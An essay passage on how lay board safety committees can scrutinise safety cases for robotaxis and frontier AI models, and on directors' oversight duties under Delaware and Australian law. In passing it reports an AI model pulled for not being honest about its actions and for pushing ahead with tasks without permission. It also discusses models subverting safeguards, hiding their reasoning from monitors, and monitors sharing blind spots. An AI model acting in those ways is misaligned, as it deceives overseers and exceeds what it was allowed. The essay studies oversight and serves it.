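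Eleven of the fire department's 74 incidents happened around the Tenderloin, a small and disadvantaged district. A service could lower the average risk across a city while raising it there. A retired judge on the committee might well be better than the head of engineering at deciding whether that is acceptable, because it is not an engineering question.

A lay director can also check what a number counts. Infobae reports that Waymo's cars had 82 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers, and that they were in 797 crashes in six months. Both can be true because the federal order behind the second figure counts any physical contact with a vehicle, person or piece of property. But a management team that wanted to reassure its board would probably present the 82 percent first. Koopman similarly thinks public dashboards of average safety figures can work as public relations material that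 plays down unusual cases.

The human baseline matters as much as Waymo's own crash count. Human drivers do not report every minor injury crash, so Waymo applies a 32 percent correction to the human figures. This may be reasonable, but a director can ask what the result would be without it. Critics object that Waymo compares new cars full of expensive sensors with an average that includes old cars and distracted drivers. They think the result mostly shows how good automatic emergency braking is. If they are right, the taxis still hurt fewer people, but the result is weaker evidence of how well the driving software would handle an unusual situation.

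With AI models, the step from evidence to claim is often harder to follow. Testing directly whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon would be dangerous, so developers use safer proxy tasks. In one example from Clymer and colleagues, the task is to correctly answer more than half of a set of questions related to bioweapon development. A lay director can ask why a model that fails this test could not still help a terrorist with some other part of building a weapon. She can tell whether the company has an answer, but probably not whether a technical answer is right.

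A director is also limited to checking inferences that somebody wrote down. Claims, arguments and evidence notation lays these out for her but cannot help with questions that nobody thought to ask.

### How doubt adds up

A safety case can look convincing at every step and still leave a lot of doubt about its conclusion. For example, to argue that a model is incapable of causing a catastrophe, a developer who follows Clymer and colleagues has to support five sub-claims:

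- A model that cannot do the proxy tasks also cannot carry out the dangerous plans that they stand for.
- The model cannot do the proxy tasks, even after engineers train it on examples of people doing them.
- This extra training reliably brings out whatever abilities the model has.
- The model will not gain the missing abilities while it is in use.
- The testers are about as good at thinking of dangerous plans as the people who might misuse the model, and as the model itself.

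Suppose the conclusion of a safety case depends on five claims, and a director is 95 percent sure of each. If the claims are independent, the chance that all five are true is 0.95 to the fifth power, or about 77 percent. If they aren't independent, the chance could be higher or lower, but it can't be below 75 percent, because five doubts of 5 percent add up to no more than 25 percent. To be at least 95 percent sure of the conclusion however the claims are related, she would need to be 99 percent sure of each.

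These percentages would be rough judgments. The model may be harmless even if one of the company's reasons for thinking so is wrong, so a 25 percent chance that the argument fails does not mean a 25 percent chance of catastrophe. But Clymer and colleagues give 0.1 percent as an example of an acceptable probability of catastrophe, and an argument with a one in four chance of failing cannot support a number that small by itself. The developer also needs other reasons, such as a large gap between what the model can do and what would be dangerous.

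When safeguards back each other up, not all of them have to work. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes layers of protection, so that if one fails, others can prevent or limit the harm. Two monitors that each miss 5 percent of dangerous actions would together miss only 0.25 percent if their mistakes are independent, but they could miss the full 5 percent if they have the same blind spot. A director can therefore ask whether every claim in a group has to be true or whether one is enough. If one is enough, the director can also ask whether a single mistake could invalidate them all.

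### Who did the testing and who objected

The process behind a safety case is probably the easiest part for a lay director to examine, because it leaves records that a non-engineer can read. TÜV SÜD's audit of Waymo largely checked process, and the auditors spent several days on site for a related audit of remote assistance. A director could do a small process audit in an afternoon by picking one claim and asking who wrote it, who checked it and when.

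OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. Ideally, the documentation would amount to a full safety case. OpenAI calls this an "aspirational north star" and admits that it will be hard to make safety cases as rigorous for AI models as they are in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

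OpenAI's guidelines include several things that a director could ask to see. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI recommends storing transcripts of what AI agents do in a form that nobody can edit, and tracking whether models recognize that they are in a test, with limits that block further progress. According to thezvi's newsletter post *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the guidelines also call for dissents in the form of "pre-mortems", in which staff imagine that a training run has gone wrong and explain why. The research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist would give approval.

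All three approvers are employees, and the newsletter says the board and members of the technical staff should ideally approve too, so that approval does not rest with one level of management. The guidelines also cover only training, so a model could satisfy all of them before anyone decides whether to release it. OpenAI's later account of its process, from November 2026, goes further and requires a safety review before a model can move from research to employee use, and again before it can move to public use. The company writes that its determinations "may be reviewed" with an internal advisory group and overseen by the board's Safety and Security Committee. The committee could fairly easily insist on "must" for the move to public release.

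A director can also ask what the testers were not allowed to see. Thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* reports that OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on November 16. One assessor, Apollo Research, will have six people inside the company for four months, with access to unreleased models, training data and researchers. Apollo plans to publish its methods, conclusions and limitations, including a list of the questions it could not assess. That list may be more useful to a committee than the conclusions, because it shows members what has not been checked.

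Checking the people behind a safety case means asking about their competence and incentives. A lay director can find out whether the engineer who signed off on the simulator gets a bonus for an on-time launch, and whether he has ever refused to sign. She will have more trouble judging his competence from a résumé.

Good answers about the process and the people do not prove the safety case's conclusion. Honest, capable engineers with no bonuses at stake could have followed every step and still failed to account for articulated buses, which bend in the middle. These checks give a director reason to think that mistakes are less likely, and that anyone who noticed one would have said so.

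### Questions for a lay committee

Research on how to review safety cases is at an early stage, and Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, call the debate about frontier AI safety cases "nascent". They describe a safety case as an argument that should be defensible as well as structured. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) holds that developers should be able to explain why they think their systems are safe enough. Barrett and colleagues ask decision-makers to be open about which parts of a case they understand and which they take on trust. These papers don't give a committee a tested list of questions, but they suggest that members should make managers defend the case in person and keep track of what they are taking on trust.

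**Which single claim would make the case fail if it were false?** The taxi company's case would fail if any of its three main claims were false, so the committee should ask which has the weakest support. The managers might admit that they know more about the steering tests than about the streets. The answer may be less obvious for an AI model. Apollo will assess four claims about OpenAI's models: that training did not reward them for subverting safeguards, that strong tests do not bring out such behavior, that the models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. A lay director can see from these claims alone that the one about detection matters most, because if a model could hide its reasoning, the absence of observed attempts would be much less reassuring.

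When a safety case argues that a model is incapable of doing harm, its weakest claim is often that extra training would reveal any hidden abilities. Clymer and colleagues wrote in 2024 that researchers did not yet understand this method's assumptions well. If managers name a different claim as the weakest, a director can ask what has changed since 2024.

Directors can ask managers what test result would have stopped the release. If no result would have, the tests could not have affected the decision. Managers should be able to give a number or describe an event, and show that they chose it before they saw the results. The taxi company, for example, might have decided to postpone the launch if the taxis hit anything in the last 10,000 simulated trips.

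Past decisions are even better evidence than stated limits. In September 2026, OpenAI dropped its planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Its head of safety systems said the model had done worse than its predecessor on tests of alignment (how well a model does what people want), had not always been honest about its actions, and had pushed ahead with tasks without permission. Sam Altman described the decision as normal practice, since the model would not have been good for users. So it isn't clear that OpenAI would have held back a model with the same safety problems if customers had loved it, and a committee member could ask about that. Still, a company that has never held back a release has less evidence to offer.

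The committee should ask for a list of every defeater, meaning a specific doubt that someone has raised about the safety case. Each entry should give the date, the person who raised the doubt, and, if it has been closed, the grounds for closing it. Without understanding every entry, a director can still see, for example, that a doubt about buses stayed open for five months and that a manager closed it two days before the launch. An empty list is also a bad sign, because any serious review of a complicated system should turn up some doubts. The list's main weakness is that it includes only the doubts that somebody thought of and felt able to write down.

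Some further questions need less explanation:

- How do the tests differ from real use, and which difference worries the engineers most?
- What has changed in the software, the streets or the users since the tests?
- Who thought the company should wait, and can the committee talk to that person without a manager in the room?
- What would make the company withdraw the system later, and how long would that take?

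The two industries differ sharply on the last question. The taxi company could recall its cars within hours. An AI developer can do the same with a model that runs on its own computers, but if it publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), anyone can keep a copy. The developer can't recall those copies if it later discovers a problem, so the committee ought to demand much stronger evidence before publication.

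### Hearing the case against release

Directors base all of these questions on a document written by people who want to launch. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson has pointed out that safety arguments often leave out important considerations, and that reviewers may not notice. After a British military aircraft with a safety case crashed, Charles Haddon-Cave raised a similar concern and proposed replacing safety cases with "risk cases" that focus on what might go wrong.

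Clymer and colleagues would keep the safety case and add a risk case, written by independent experts who look for ways the system could cause harm. The two sides would respond to each other several times and argue in person before the decision-makers. They compare this to putting an AI system on trial. They also point to the FDA's advisory committees as a useful model, where outside experts discuss a product, largely on the public record, and then formally vote. They had regulators in mind, but a board committee could do much the same. At the taxi company, it might pay a small team to spend a month with the simulator and the route map and then make the best argument against launching.

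This suits lay directors. A director who reads only the safety case has to think of the missing buses herself, but if the opponents point them out in their report, she only has to notice that the company has no good reply. If the two sides disagree about a fact, she can ask which test would settle it and delay the release until someone has run that test.

The opponents who write a risk case may exaggerate, because their job is to find fault, and experts can disagree about questions that no layperson can judge. The opponents may also find nothing because they had little time or poor access, and the company could then present that result as evidence of safety. Clymer and colleagues want at least as much expert effort to go into risk cases as into safety cases, and they suggest that regulators fund the work. This would be expensive at a frontier AI company, where the best-informed people are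 mostly employees. A committee could roughly gauge how good the opponents are by asking engineers to plant a few known flaws in the material and counting how many the opponents find.

### Fluent but wrong answers

A skeptic could still argue that the questions are useless. The people answering them will be intelligent and well prepared, and may have a capable AI model to help with the drafting. A company whose simulator has no articulated buses could produce a well-organized document with a plausible weakest claim, a sensible stopping rule and a list of closed doubts. If the engineers have fooled themselves, they will give sincere answers that are wrong, and a lay director will have no way to tell.

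I think this objection has no complete answer, but it is weaker against some questions than others. Anyone can write a good explanation after the fact. It is much harder to produce a stopping rule dated last March, a record that no one can edit, or a colleague who will give the same account in private. It is harder still to make a prediction that comes true. Before the taxi company begins supervised driving on a new street, the committee could ask the engineers to predict in writing how often the safety driver will have to take over. If they predict once every 2,000 miles and it happens once every 150, the directors learn, without doing any engineering, that the engineers understand the taxi less well than they believed.

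This also bears on the argument's second step, which requires directors to have reasons to trust the safety case that do not come from management. That requirement is too strict. A correct prediction by management is a good reason for trust if the company cannot control the result, and so is an admission that hurts the company, such as OpenAI's statement that its newest model had become less honest. Directors need information that would probably have looked different if the system were unsafe. Much of it will have to come from outside management, because managers can control many results, including those of their own simulator.

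Spot checks also help, within limits. Suppose a safety case rests on 200 pieces of evidence, 20 of them faulty. An expert who checks 20 at random has about an 89 percent chance of finding at least one faulty piece. If only one piece is faulty, her chance of finding it is 10 percent, and that piece might be critical. Random checks will therefore usually expose a generally careless company but will probably miss a careful company's single mistake. A director can choose the 20 pieces herself, but she needs someone to check them who knows the subject and is independent of the managers who want to launch.

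## What corporate law asks of directors who oversee safety

Directors who press managers on a safety case, or hire someone to test its evidence, do much more than the law requires. Most of the companies that signed the White House accord are Delaware corporations. Delaware courts consider whether directors made an honest effort to oversee the company, and they rarely examine whether that effort worked.

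### Two ways to breach the duty

Lawyers call Delaware's duty of oversight the Caremark duty, after a 1996 case about a health-care company whose employees had made illegal payments to doctors. Directors can breach it in two ways:

- They make no good-faith effort to set up a system that brings the company's main risks to the board.
- They have a system but consciously fail to monitor it, or they consciously ignore a red flag, which is a warning that called for a response.

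Oversight claims against directors require bad faith. Morgan Zurn, the Delaware judge who ruled on oversight lawsuits against Boeing's directors in 2021 and 2026, explains in *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation* (2026) that the directors must have known they were not doing their job, and that even gross negligence is not enough.

The distinction between negligence and bad faith matters because it affects whether directors have to pay damages themselves. Akin's *Does AI Care About Caremark?* (2026) notes that a company can excuse its directors from liability for breaching the duty of care, but not for bad faith. A director who skims a safety case and misses an obvious weakness will probably pay nothing, while one who sees the weakness, understands that she has to act and does nothing might be personally liable.

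These cases are also hard to start. The claim belongs to the company, so stockholders who sue on its behalf must first show that the board could not decide impartially whether to bring it, usually because many of the directors would probably be liable themselves. The stockholders must show this with specific facts before they can question witnesses. In most of the important rulings, including both Boeing rulings, the court therefore decided only whether the lawsuit could continue. It assumed that the stockholders' well-supported allegations were true and did not find that anyone had done wrong.

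### Food safety at Blue Bell

For years stockholders almost always lost at this early stage. *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) showed how they could win. It concerned Blue Bell Creameries, a Texas ice-cream maker whose products caused a listeria outbreak in 2015. Three people died, and the company had to recall everything it sold.

Blue Bell's board had no committee for food safety, no schedule for discussing it and no rule requiring managers to pass on safety reports. Managers had received several warnings about listeria in the years before the outbreak, but the board's minutes contained no sign that the directors had heard about them. The company replied that it followed food safety regulations and that managers regularly briefed the board on operations. Delaware's Supreme Court did not think this showed that the directors had tried to monitor food safety. Blue Bell made only ice cream, so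 the court treated food safety as "mission critical" and let the lawsuit continue.

Strine, whose advice on board committees came up earlier, wrote the opinion as chief justice. It left directors wide discretion over what kind of oversight system to build, so the legal minimum is fairly low. A board that regularly discusses its most dangerous risk and requires managers to report on it has probably met that minimum.

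A robotaxi company resembles Blue Bell because it has one main product and that product can kill people. An AI developer's position is less certain. Stanford Law School's *The Ungovernable Machine* argues that courts could plausibly treat safety at companies whose AI systems improve themselves the way they treated food safety at Blue Bell, but it acknowledges that no court has yet done so. *Marchand* involved an immediate physical danger in an industry with established safety rules, and Delaware judges have not automatically extended its reasoning to software.

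### Boeing before the safety committee

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Stockholders sued the directors, and in September 2021 Zurn allowed the main claims against them to go ahead. According to Debevoise's *Delaware Court Dismisses Boeing Caremark Claims* (2026), the claims survived because the board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety and received no regular safety reports. For an airliner manufacturer, this failure was much like Blue Bell's. Zurn also accepted, at that stage, that the directors might have consciously disregarded a red flag, the first crash.

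The two sides settled that November, and the court approved the terms in March 2022. Boeing received $237.5 million and agreed to many reforms. Its board would have an independent Aerospace Safety Committee, and a new internal safety organization would report to both the committee and Boeing's chief engineer. At least three directors would have knowledge or experience of aviation, engineering or product safety, and the chief executive could no longer chair the board.

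Few AI companies have promised safety oversight as thorough as that of Boeing's board. The board's safety committee had independent members with extensive relevant expertise, and it met at least 23 times between January 2022 and July 2024. The full board met at least every two months and discussed aircraft safety each time. Directors received metrics on known risks, reports on safety incidents and updates on a confidential channel for employees' concerns. Managers also told them about a program that deliberately left debris in aircraft to see whether inspectors would find it.

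### The door plug

On January 5, 2024, a panel called a door plug blew out of the side of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX at about 15,000 feet as the plane climbed out of Portland, Oregon. The pilots landed safely, and seven passengers and a crew member had minor injuries.

Four bolts should have held the door plug in place. The fuselage had arrived from a supplier with defective rivets, and Boeing workers removed the bolts to reach the rivets. Nobody on the job that day had experience opening and closing door plugs. The workers replaced the rivets but did not put the bolts back. They made no record of the removal and closed the plug without a quality inspection. Boeing then delivered the aircraft to the airline.

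The safety committee met within a day and twice more the following week. Regulators grounded 171 aircraft and later accused Boeing of 97 failures to comply with their rules. Accident investigators traced the missing bolts to "systemic nonconformance issues". Stockholders sued again, and some supporters of the new lawsuit hoped it would lead to stiffer liability for a company that fails again after promising reform, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chancery Faces Boeing Again in ‘Repeat Offender’ Suit* (2026).

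Zurn dismissed the case on August 13, 2026. The stockholders had filled 95 pages with quotations from board reports, arguing that nearly every update on manufacturing problems was a red flag. She held that a red flag has to reach the directors, make the need to act very clear and point to the kind of misconduct that later caused the harm. The reports failed this test for several reasons:

- **Many described ordinary business risks.** The board knew that Boeing had many new and inexperienced workers and that suppliers' defects were forcing it to redo work. Neither was illegal, and courts give directors much more freedom over business risks than over compliance with the law.
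- **Some described problems that managers were already addressing.** Workers were wrongly certifying manufacturing steps as complete. A 2023 report admitted that the rate had stayed steady since 2021, without "meaningful improvement", but it also described new training and a search for causes.
- **Some had no established link to the accident.** The stockholders did not show that stray debris or poor control of tools had anything to do with the missing bolts.
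- **Some were too vague.** Reports in 2022 and 2023 mentioned that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had sent letters of investigation and notices of formal action. The stockholders could not show that the directors knew what these were about.

The stockholders thought Boeing could not meet its production targets safely, and they also blamed the board for approving them. Zurn found no claim that the targets broke any law, and she noted that managers had pushed them back when problems arose. She thought the board had seen yellow flags at most.

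The vague reports are the most troubling part of the case. The government later disclosed that the FAA had taken many actions since 2019 over Boeing's policy on removals, and workers had failed to record a removal before the door plug blew out. The notices may well have been the most relevant warning the board received. A director who had asked what they were about could have learned of a problem with removals in time to fix it, but asking would also have strengthened the stockholders' case against her.

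### A working system or a good record

The two Boeing rulings reward boards that set up a system for hearing about safety and pay attention to it, but they do not directly reward a system for making the aircraft safer. The wrong certifications continued at about the same rate for years, but the directors were protected because managers kept reporting the problem along with their latest plan to fix it.

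Zurn had a good reason for this, since boards would have an incentive to ask for fewer reports if every report of a problem counted against the directors who received it. She warned against turning a best practice into evidence of disloyalty. Judges are also poorly placed to decide, years later, how quickly a factory should have improved. But a safety committee has no reason to use the same standard. It could have given the managers six months to bring the rate down and slowed production if they failed.

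The rulings also make the written record very important. In June 2025, Zurn had paused formal evidence-gathering until she decided whether to dismiss the case. According to Mondaq's *Delaware Court of Chancery Reaffirms Bar Against Discovery to Plead Demand Futility*, the stockholders could not use documents that the parties had exchanged in a related federal case. They had to rely mainly on the books and records that stockholders can demand before they sue. Debevoise adds that changes to Delaware's rules in 2025 made formal board materials especially important, and it advises boards to record each risk with its cause, the person responsible and the response.

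A conscientious board could produce such a record by doing its job, but a less conscientious one could have its lawyers write something similar, with a response listed beside each risk. A judge who sees only the board papers might struggle to tell the two apart, so the law probably rewards both. The record would still be somewhat useful, because a safety committee can check the next year whether the responses did what the managers promised.

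A detailed record can also hurt directors. *Boeing Decision Appears to Narrow Potential Caremark Liability for Directors and Officers* (Yim, Cohen and colleagues) contrasts the Boeing ruling with a 2025 case about Regions Bank. The bank's directors allegedly learned of illegal practices and took a year and a half to end them, while the company worked out how to replace the lost revenue. Another Delaware judge let the lawsuit continue. She also accepted that a complaint from a disgruntled former executive could be a red flag, and that several weaker warnings could add up to one.

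Yim and colleagues read the Boeing decision as a return to a narrower view of directors' liability. Skadden's *Delaware Court Reaffirms Deference to Directors* (2026) describes it as merely confirming long-standing law. The facts may explain the difference between the cases. Regions' directors allegedly knew that the bank was breaking the law and chose to let the violations continue for a while, but nobody showed that Boeing's directors had made such a choice.

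### Business risk at an AI company

Delaware courts have never held directors liable merely for failing to monitor a business risk, as distinct from illegal conduct. Stanford Law School points to the dismissal of a lawsuit against directors of SolarWinds, a software company that hackers used to get into its customers' networks. Few laws specify how safe an AI model must be, so if a model does serious damage without the company having broken any law, its directors may also be able to argue that they only failed to monitor a business risk.

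Suppose the invented taxi company's safety committee reads, on page 40 of a report, that the simulator contains no articulated buses and that engineers plan to add them in the spring. The committee approves the launch anyway, and a taxi hits an articulated bus. After the second Boeing ruling, a court would probably treat the report as a yellow flag and the engineers' plan as a response to it. The directors would face a much greater risk of liability if the company's permit required tests with every common type of vehicle and they knew the company had not done those tests.

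New laws could therefore strengthen the duty of oversight without changing corporate law. California's SB 53 requires the largest AI developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. They must also summarize for the state their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. If directors received a report that the company was ignoring its framework, they would have been warned of a breach of the law, which they cannot treat as an ordinary business risk. But Akin thinks AI regulation is still too fragmented for directors to know how much oversight is enough.

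In a 2023 case about McDonald's, a Delaware judge held that the duty also applies to officers, who must watch for problems in their own areas and report red flags upward. A head of safety who hid the gap in the simulator from the board might therefore be liable. However, when stockholders sue, the board normally decides whether the company should pursue claims against its officers. Zurn dismissed the claims against Boeing's officers after finding that its directors could make that decision impartially.

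### Relying on experts

Delaware law also sets out fairly clearly when directors may rely on information they cannot check. Section 141(e) of its corporate code fully protects directors who rely in good faith on company records and on information from officers, employees and other board committees. The same protection covers reliance on outside experts if the experts were chosen with reasonable care and the directors reasonably believe them competent. Michael Peregrine and Aaron Sorensen, writing on the CLS Blue Sky Blog in October 2026, trace this right to the board's power to delegate daily operations to management.

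Each of the conditions matters for a safety committee:

- **Good faith** rules out relying on a report that the director believes to be wrong. It also rules out blind reliance. In a famous 1985 case, Delaware's Supreme Court refused to protect directors who had approved the sale of their company after a 20-minute talk by its chief executive, with no written analysis and few questions.
- **Competence** depends on the claim. An audit of how a company manages its safety case would probably not protect a director who relied on it to show that the cars can detect an articulated bus.
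- **Reasonable care in selection** is easiest to show if the committee interviewed several candidates and asked about their other work for the company. A committee that accepts the chief executive's old friend without asking questions would have a harder time defending itself.

Under section 141(e), directors do not have to verify a safety case before they can lawfully rely on it. This does not settle whether they can oversee one. The law determines who is liable when that reliance turns out to be misplaced, and a director who relied on a safety case that was wrong can still have a complete defense.

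### Independent assessment in Australia

Australian law requires more. Under section 189 of the Corporations Act, directors may rely on employees, professional advisers, experts and fellow directors only in good faith and after making an independent assessment of the information or advice. The statute takes into account how well the director knows the company and how complex its business is, so she does not have to repeat the expert's work. But she has to think about the advice herself, not just find a reputable person to give it.

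Andrew Bell, the chief justice of New South Wales, discussed this rule in a May 2026 lecture on directors and AI. According to Better Boards' *AI in the Boardroom* (2026), he asked how a director can independently assess advice when neither the data nor the reasoning behind it is "known or knowable", which he called the black-box problem. He also raised the case of a human adviser who has used AI. The director might then need grounds for trusting both the adviser's competence and the adviser's use of the system.

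Bell was talking about AI that advises a board, but a safety case for an AI model can raise the same problem. A director can assess at least part of its written argument. She has much less to assess if the argument rests on what happens inside a model whose workings its own engineers do not fully understand. The problem is worst when the safety case relies on assurances from credible AI advisers, as Clymer and colleagues imagine for very powerful systems. Section 189 covers only advice from people, so an Australian director could not use it to justify relying directly on an AI adviser's answer.

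The Australian rule seems better suited to safety, because a director who has to assess the advice will probably ask more questions about it. The rule may not make her much more likely to lose in court. In March 2026, an Australian judge found that two former executives of the casino company Star Entertainment had breached their duties over its handling of money-laundering risks, but cleared all seven non-executive directors. The judgment also discussed how much information the board had to absorb, which matters because directors will struggle to assess advice independently if the papers are too long to read.

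### Duties to the company and people on the road

Under both Boeing rulings, the directors owed their duties to the company and its stockholders. The plaintiffs in the second case, which concerned the door plug, were public pension funds from Ohio and Oklahoma. The $237.5 million from the first settlement went to Boeing because the stockholders had sued on its behalf. Families of the people who died in the crashes had to get compensation in other ways, including $444.5 million that Boeing agreed to pay them in a 2025 deal with the Justice Department.

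A safety committee could fully meet its legal duty and still approve a launch that endangers pedestrians, if the launch is lawful and the directors honestly believe it is good for the company. The pedestrians would have no claim against the directors under *Caremark*. The duty takes account of pedestrians' injuries only when they affect the company, for example through fines, lawsuits or lost customers. Directors cannot knowingly have a company break safety laws to make money, even if the profits would exceed the fines, but this rule protects the public only from conduct that those laws prohibit.

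A company can change whose interests its directors must consider by becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose charter commits it to a public purpose. In Delaware, directors of such a company must balance that purpose with the stockholders' financial interests and the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and so is OpenAI's for-profit business. A director of either can vote for a costly delay without having to argue that stockholders will eventually profit from it.

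This lets directors protect the public but puts little pressure on them to do it. The people at risk still cannot sue, and stockholders generally need at least 2 percent of the shares to challenge how directors balance the interests. The directors could also give the public's interests some weight and decide to launch anyway. OpenAI's agreement with the two attorneys general is stricter. On questions of safety and security, directors of the for-profit business may consider only its mission, not the stockholders' financial interests. State officials can also press the company to keep to those terms, which an injured pedestrian could not do.

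Strine instead proposes making companies pay for harm to outsiders through strict liability, which would cover people walking near a driverless car. A company could not defend itself by claiming that it did not understand its own AI. To stop companies from putting dangerous products in subsidiaries with no money, he would make parent companies liable, up the chain of ownership, until victims reached one that could pay in full.

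Strict liability works best for harms a company can afford. A robotaxi company can pay for a crash, and its insurer will probably insist on precautions. No AI developer could pay for a catastrophe, so its stockholders would bear only part of the loss. Strine himself points out that stockholders often keep the profits already paid to them from harmful products. Strict liability would also leave the *Caremark* duty much as it is, because a crash that costs the company money without breaking any law would still be a business risk.

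### Nevada and Texas

Some companies have left Delaware or never incorporated there. Tesla and SpaceX are Texas corporations, and xAI was first incorporated in Nevada. Skadden notes that other states have been trying to attract companies by arguing that Delaware is too hard on directors.

Nevada's statute makes directors personally liable for breaching their duty of care or loyalty only if the breach involves intentional misconduct, fraud or a knowing violation of the law. A stockholder of a Delaware corporation can win by showing that directors consciously ignored a red flag, but in Nevada she might also have to show that they knew it was wrong to ignore it.

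Texas adopted similar protections in 2025 for listed companies and for others that choose them. It also lets listed companies set a minimum stake, of up to 3 percent of the shares, that stockholders must hold to sue on the company's behalf. Tesla, which is developing robotaxis, has set its minimum at 3 percent. At a company worth $1 trillion with the same minimum, a stockholder or group would need $30 billion of stock to bring a case like the ones against Boeing's directors.

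Neither state has Delaware's long history of oversight rulings, so it is hard to predict how their courts would treat a board that never discussed safety. The CLS Blue Sky Blog's November 2026 news listings include the first decisions from Nevada's business court. A safety committee in either state can follow the same practices as one in Delaware, but its members would have less reason to fear a lawsuit if they didn't.

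## The information gap between outside directors and management

Wherever a company is incorporated, its directors can act only on problems they hear about. The third step of the argument against board committees is that outside directors learn about the company only from management. This is roughly true on most boards, because directors have little time and managers prepare nearly everything the directors read. But a board can change this, and some ways of getting information without going through management are inexpensive.

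### Hours, meetings and pages

Directors of American listed companies seem to spend about 240 to 320 hours a year on a board. *2025 Inside the Public Company Boardroom* (Sikora, 2025) reports a National Association of Corporate Directors survey in which independent directors' time had risen from under 250 hours a year to over 300 within a decade. The recruitment firm Spencer Stuart (2024) found an average of 242 hours at public companies. An earlier survey by the firm gave 321 hours, but only 95 directors replied, and they came from both public and private companies. The drop between the two Spencer Stuart surveys is probably due to differences in who answered, since 70 percent of directors in the later one said their hours had increased.

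A full-time engineer works 300 hours in less than eight weeks. Directors also spread their hours thinly over the year. According to Spencer Stuart (2025), S&P 500 boards met 7.1 times a year on average, down from 8.1 a decade earlier, and their audit committees met 8.1 times.

AI companies release models at least as often as that. In 2025 OpenAI released at least eight new models or groups of models, from o3-mini in January to GPT-5.2 in December. GPT-4.1 and o3 came out within two days of each other in April. A committee that met every two months would have had to consider some of these models before they were finished, call special meetings, or hear about them after their release.

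The documents are also long. AI companies publish a system card with most major models, describing what the model can do and how it performed in safety tests. The card is often the closest thing to a full safety case that the public gets. Anthropic's system card for Claude 4 was about 120 pages in May 2025, and the one for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 was more than 200. At three minutes a page, a director would need ten hours to read 200 pages, or 80 hours a year if the company released eight models with cards that long.

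Vehicle companies rarely publish their complete safety cases, so the length of those cases is harder to estimate. If a case rests on 200 pieces of evidence, a director who spends 15 minutes on each needs 50 hours to review them all.

Few directors have that much time for one committee. In the earlier Spencer Stuart survey, only 43 percent of public company audit committee members spent six or more hours a month on committee work. At six hours a month, or 72 a year, a safety committee member could not quite finish reading the system cards and would have no time left to question anyone about them. She could work longer hours, but Sikora warns that beyond some point extra time raises doubts about a director's independence.

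Management usually decides what directors see. In Corporate Board Member's *What Directors Think 2026* (2026), a survey of 200 American directors conducted in September and October 2025, 53 percent said they did not often receive real-time data between meetings. The 58 percent who wanted fewer presentations mostly wanted the time for strategic planning, which might leave even less time for safety.

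### Why a strict board can hear less

Even a director with unlimited time would depend on what managers chose to tell her. Directors both advise and monitor the chief executive, and *A Theory of Friendly Boards* (Adams and Ferreira, 2007) models how the two jobs interfere. A chief executive who reveals more to the board gets better advice but also closer monitoring. Independent directors are tougher monitors, so he has more reason to keep things from them. The paper concludes that a management-friendly board can sometimes be best for a company.

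An example with invented numbers shows how this works. Suppose the chief executive of the taxi company privately doubts his simulator. If he tells the board, he gets advice worth 5 points to him, but he loses 20 points if the directors postpone the launch. A friendly board would postpone in 10 percent of such cases, so he would lose 2 points on average and gain 5 by telling it, and he does. A strict board would postpone in half of such cases, so he would lose 10 points on average, and he keeps quiet. The friendly board therefore postpones one in ten of these launches, while the strict board postpones none because it never hears about the doubts.

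With these numbers, a stricter board makes the taxis safer until the chance of a postponement passes 25 percent. Above that level, he tells the directors nothing.

This changes if the directors have another source. If the chief executive hides the doubts from the strict board, suppose there is an even chance that employees will reveal them and that he will lose 20 points for being caught. He then loses 10 points on average by staying silent. If he tells the board himself, he loses 10 points but gains 5, so he is better off telling. A second source can therefore make management's own reports more honest, as well as revealing things that management left out.

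The model also assumes that the chief executive can choose what to disclose. A board can limit that choice by writing down which events managers must report and how soon. Boeing's board had not done this for aircraft safety before the two 737 MAX crashes. A safety committee can also leave most of the advising to the rest of the board, but managers would then gain less from confiding in it, so it would need firm reporting rules from the beginning.

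### Boards that had to add outsiders

Whether outside directors help a company is hard to test because struggling companies often add them, so a simple comparison would make the outsiders look like the cause of the trouble. *When are outside directors effective?* (Duchin, Matsusaka and Ozbas, 2010) avoids this problem by studying companies that were forced to add them. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 required listed companies to have audit committees made up entirely of independent directors, and the stock exchanges soon required most boards to have an independent majority. Some companies already complied, while others had to add outsiders regardless of how well they were doing. The paper uses the difference between the two groups to estimate how outside directors affect performance.

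Duchin, Matsusaka and Ozbas (2007), an earlier draft of the same paper, covers 2,897 companies from 1996 to 2005. About 36 percent of them did not meet the new requirements in 2000. Duchin and colleagues estimated how hard it was for an outsider to learn about each company by looking at the stock analysts who forecast its earnings. They classed a company as hard to learn about if few analysts followed it, or if the analysts' forecasts were inaccurate or varied widely.

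In a 2007 draft paper, outside directors made no difference to performance on average. They improved it where information was easy to get and worsened it where it was hard to get. The draft gives the effect of raising the share of outsiders on a board by one standard deviation, a typical difference between one company's board and the average. The figures may have changed before publication.

| Measure of performance | Where information is cheap | Where information is costly |
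|---|---|---|
| Return on assets (yearly operating profit as a share of assets) | 1.6 percentage points higher | 2.2 percentage points lower |
| Tobin's Q (the company's market value relative to the book value of its assets) | 11 percent higher | 17.8 percent lower |

These are large effects. For a company with $10 billion of assets, 2.2 percentage points is $220 million a year.

An AI developer or robotaxi company probably belongs in the right-hand column, since its technology is new and much of it is secret. But the study measured profits, and a committee that postponed a dangerous launch would also reduce profits, at least for a while. Analysts' forecasts are a poor guide to how easily a director could learn what is missing from a simulator. The study is therefore good evidence that badly informed outsiders can make a company perform worse, but only indirect evidence about safety.

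A company probably gains more from outside directors if it also makes information easier for them to get. Appointing four independent directors and sending them the same slides as before might do no good.

### What a second source is worth

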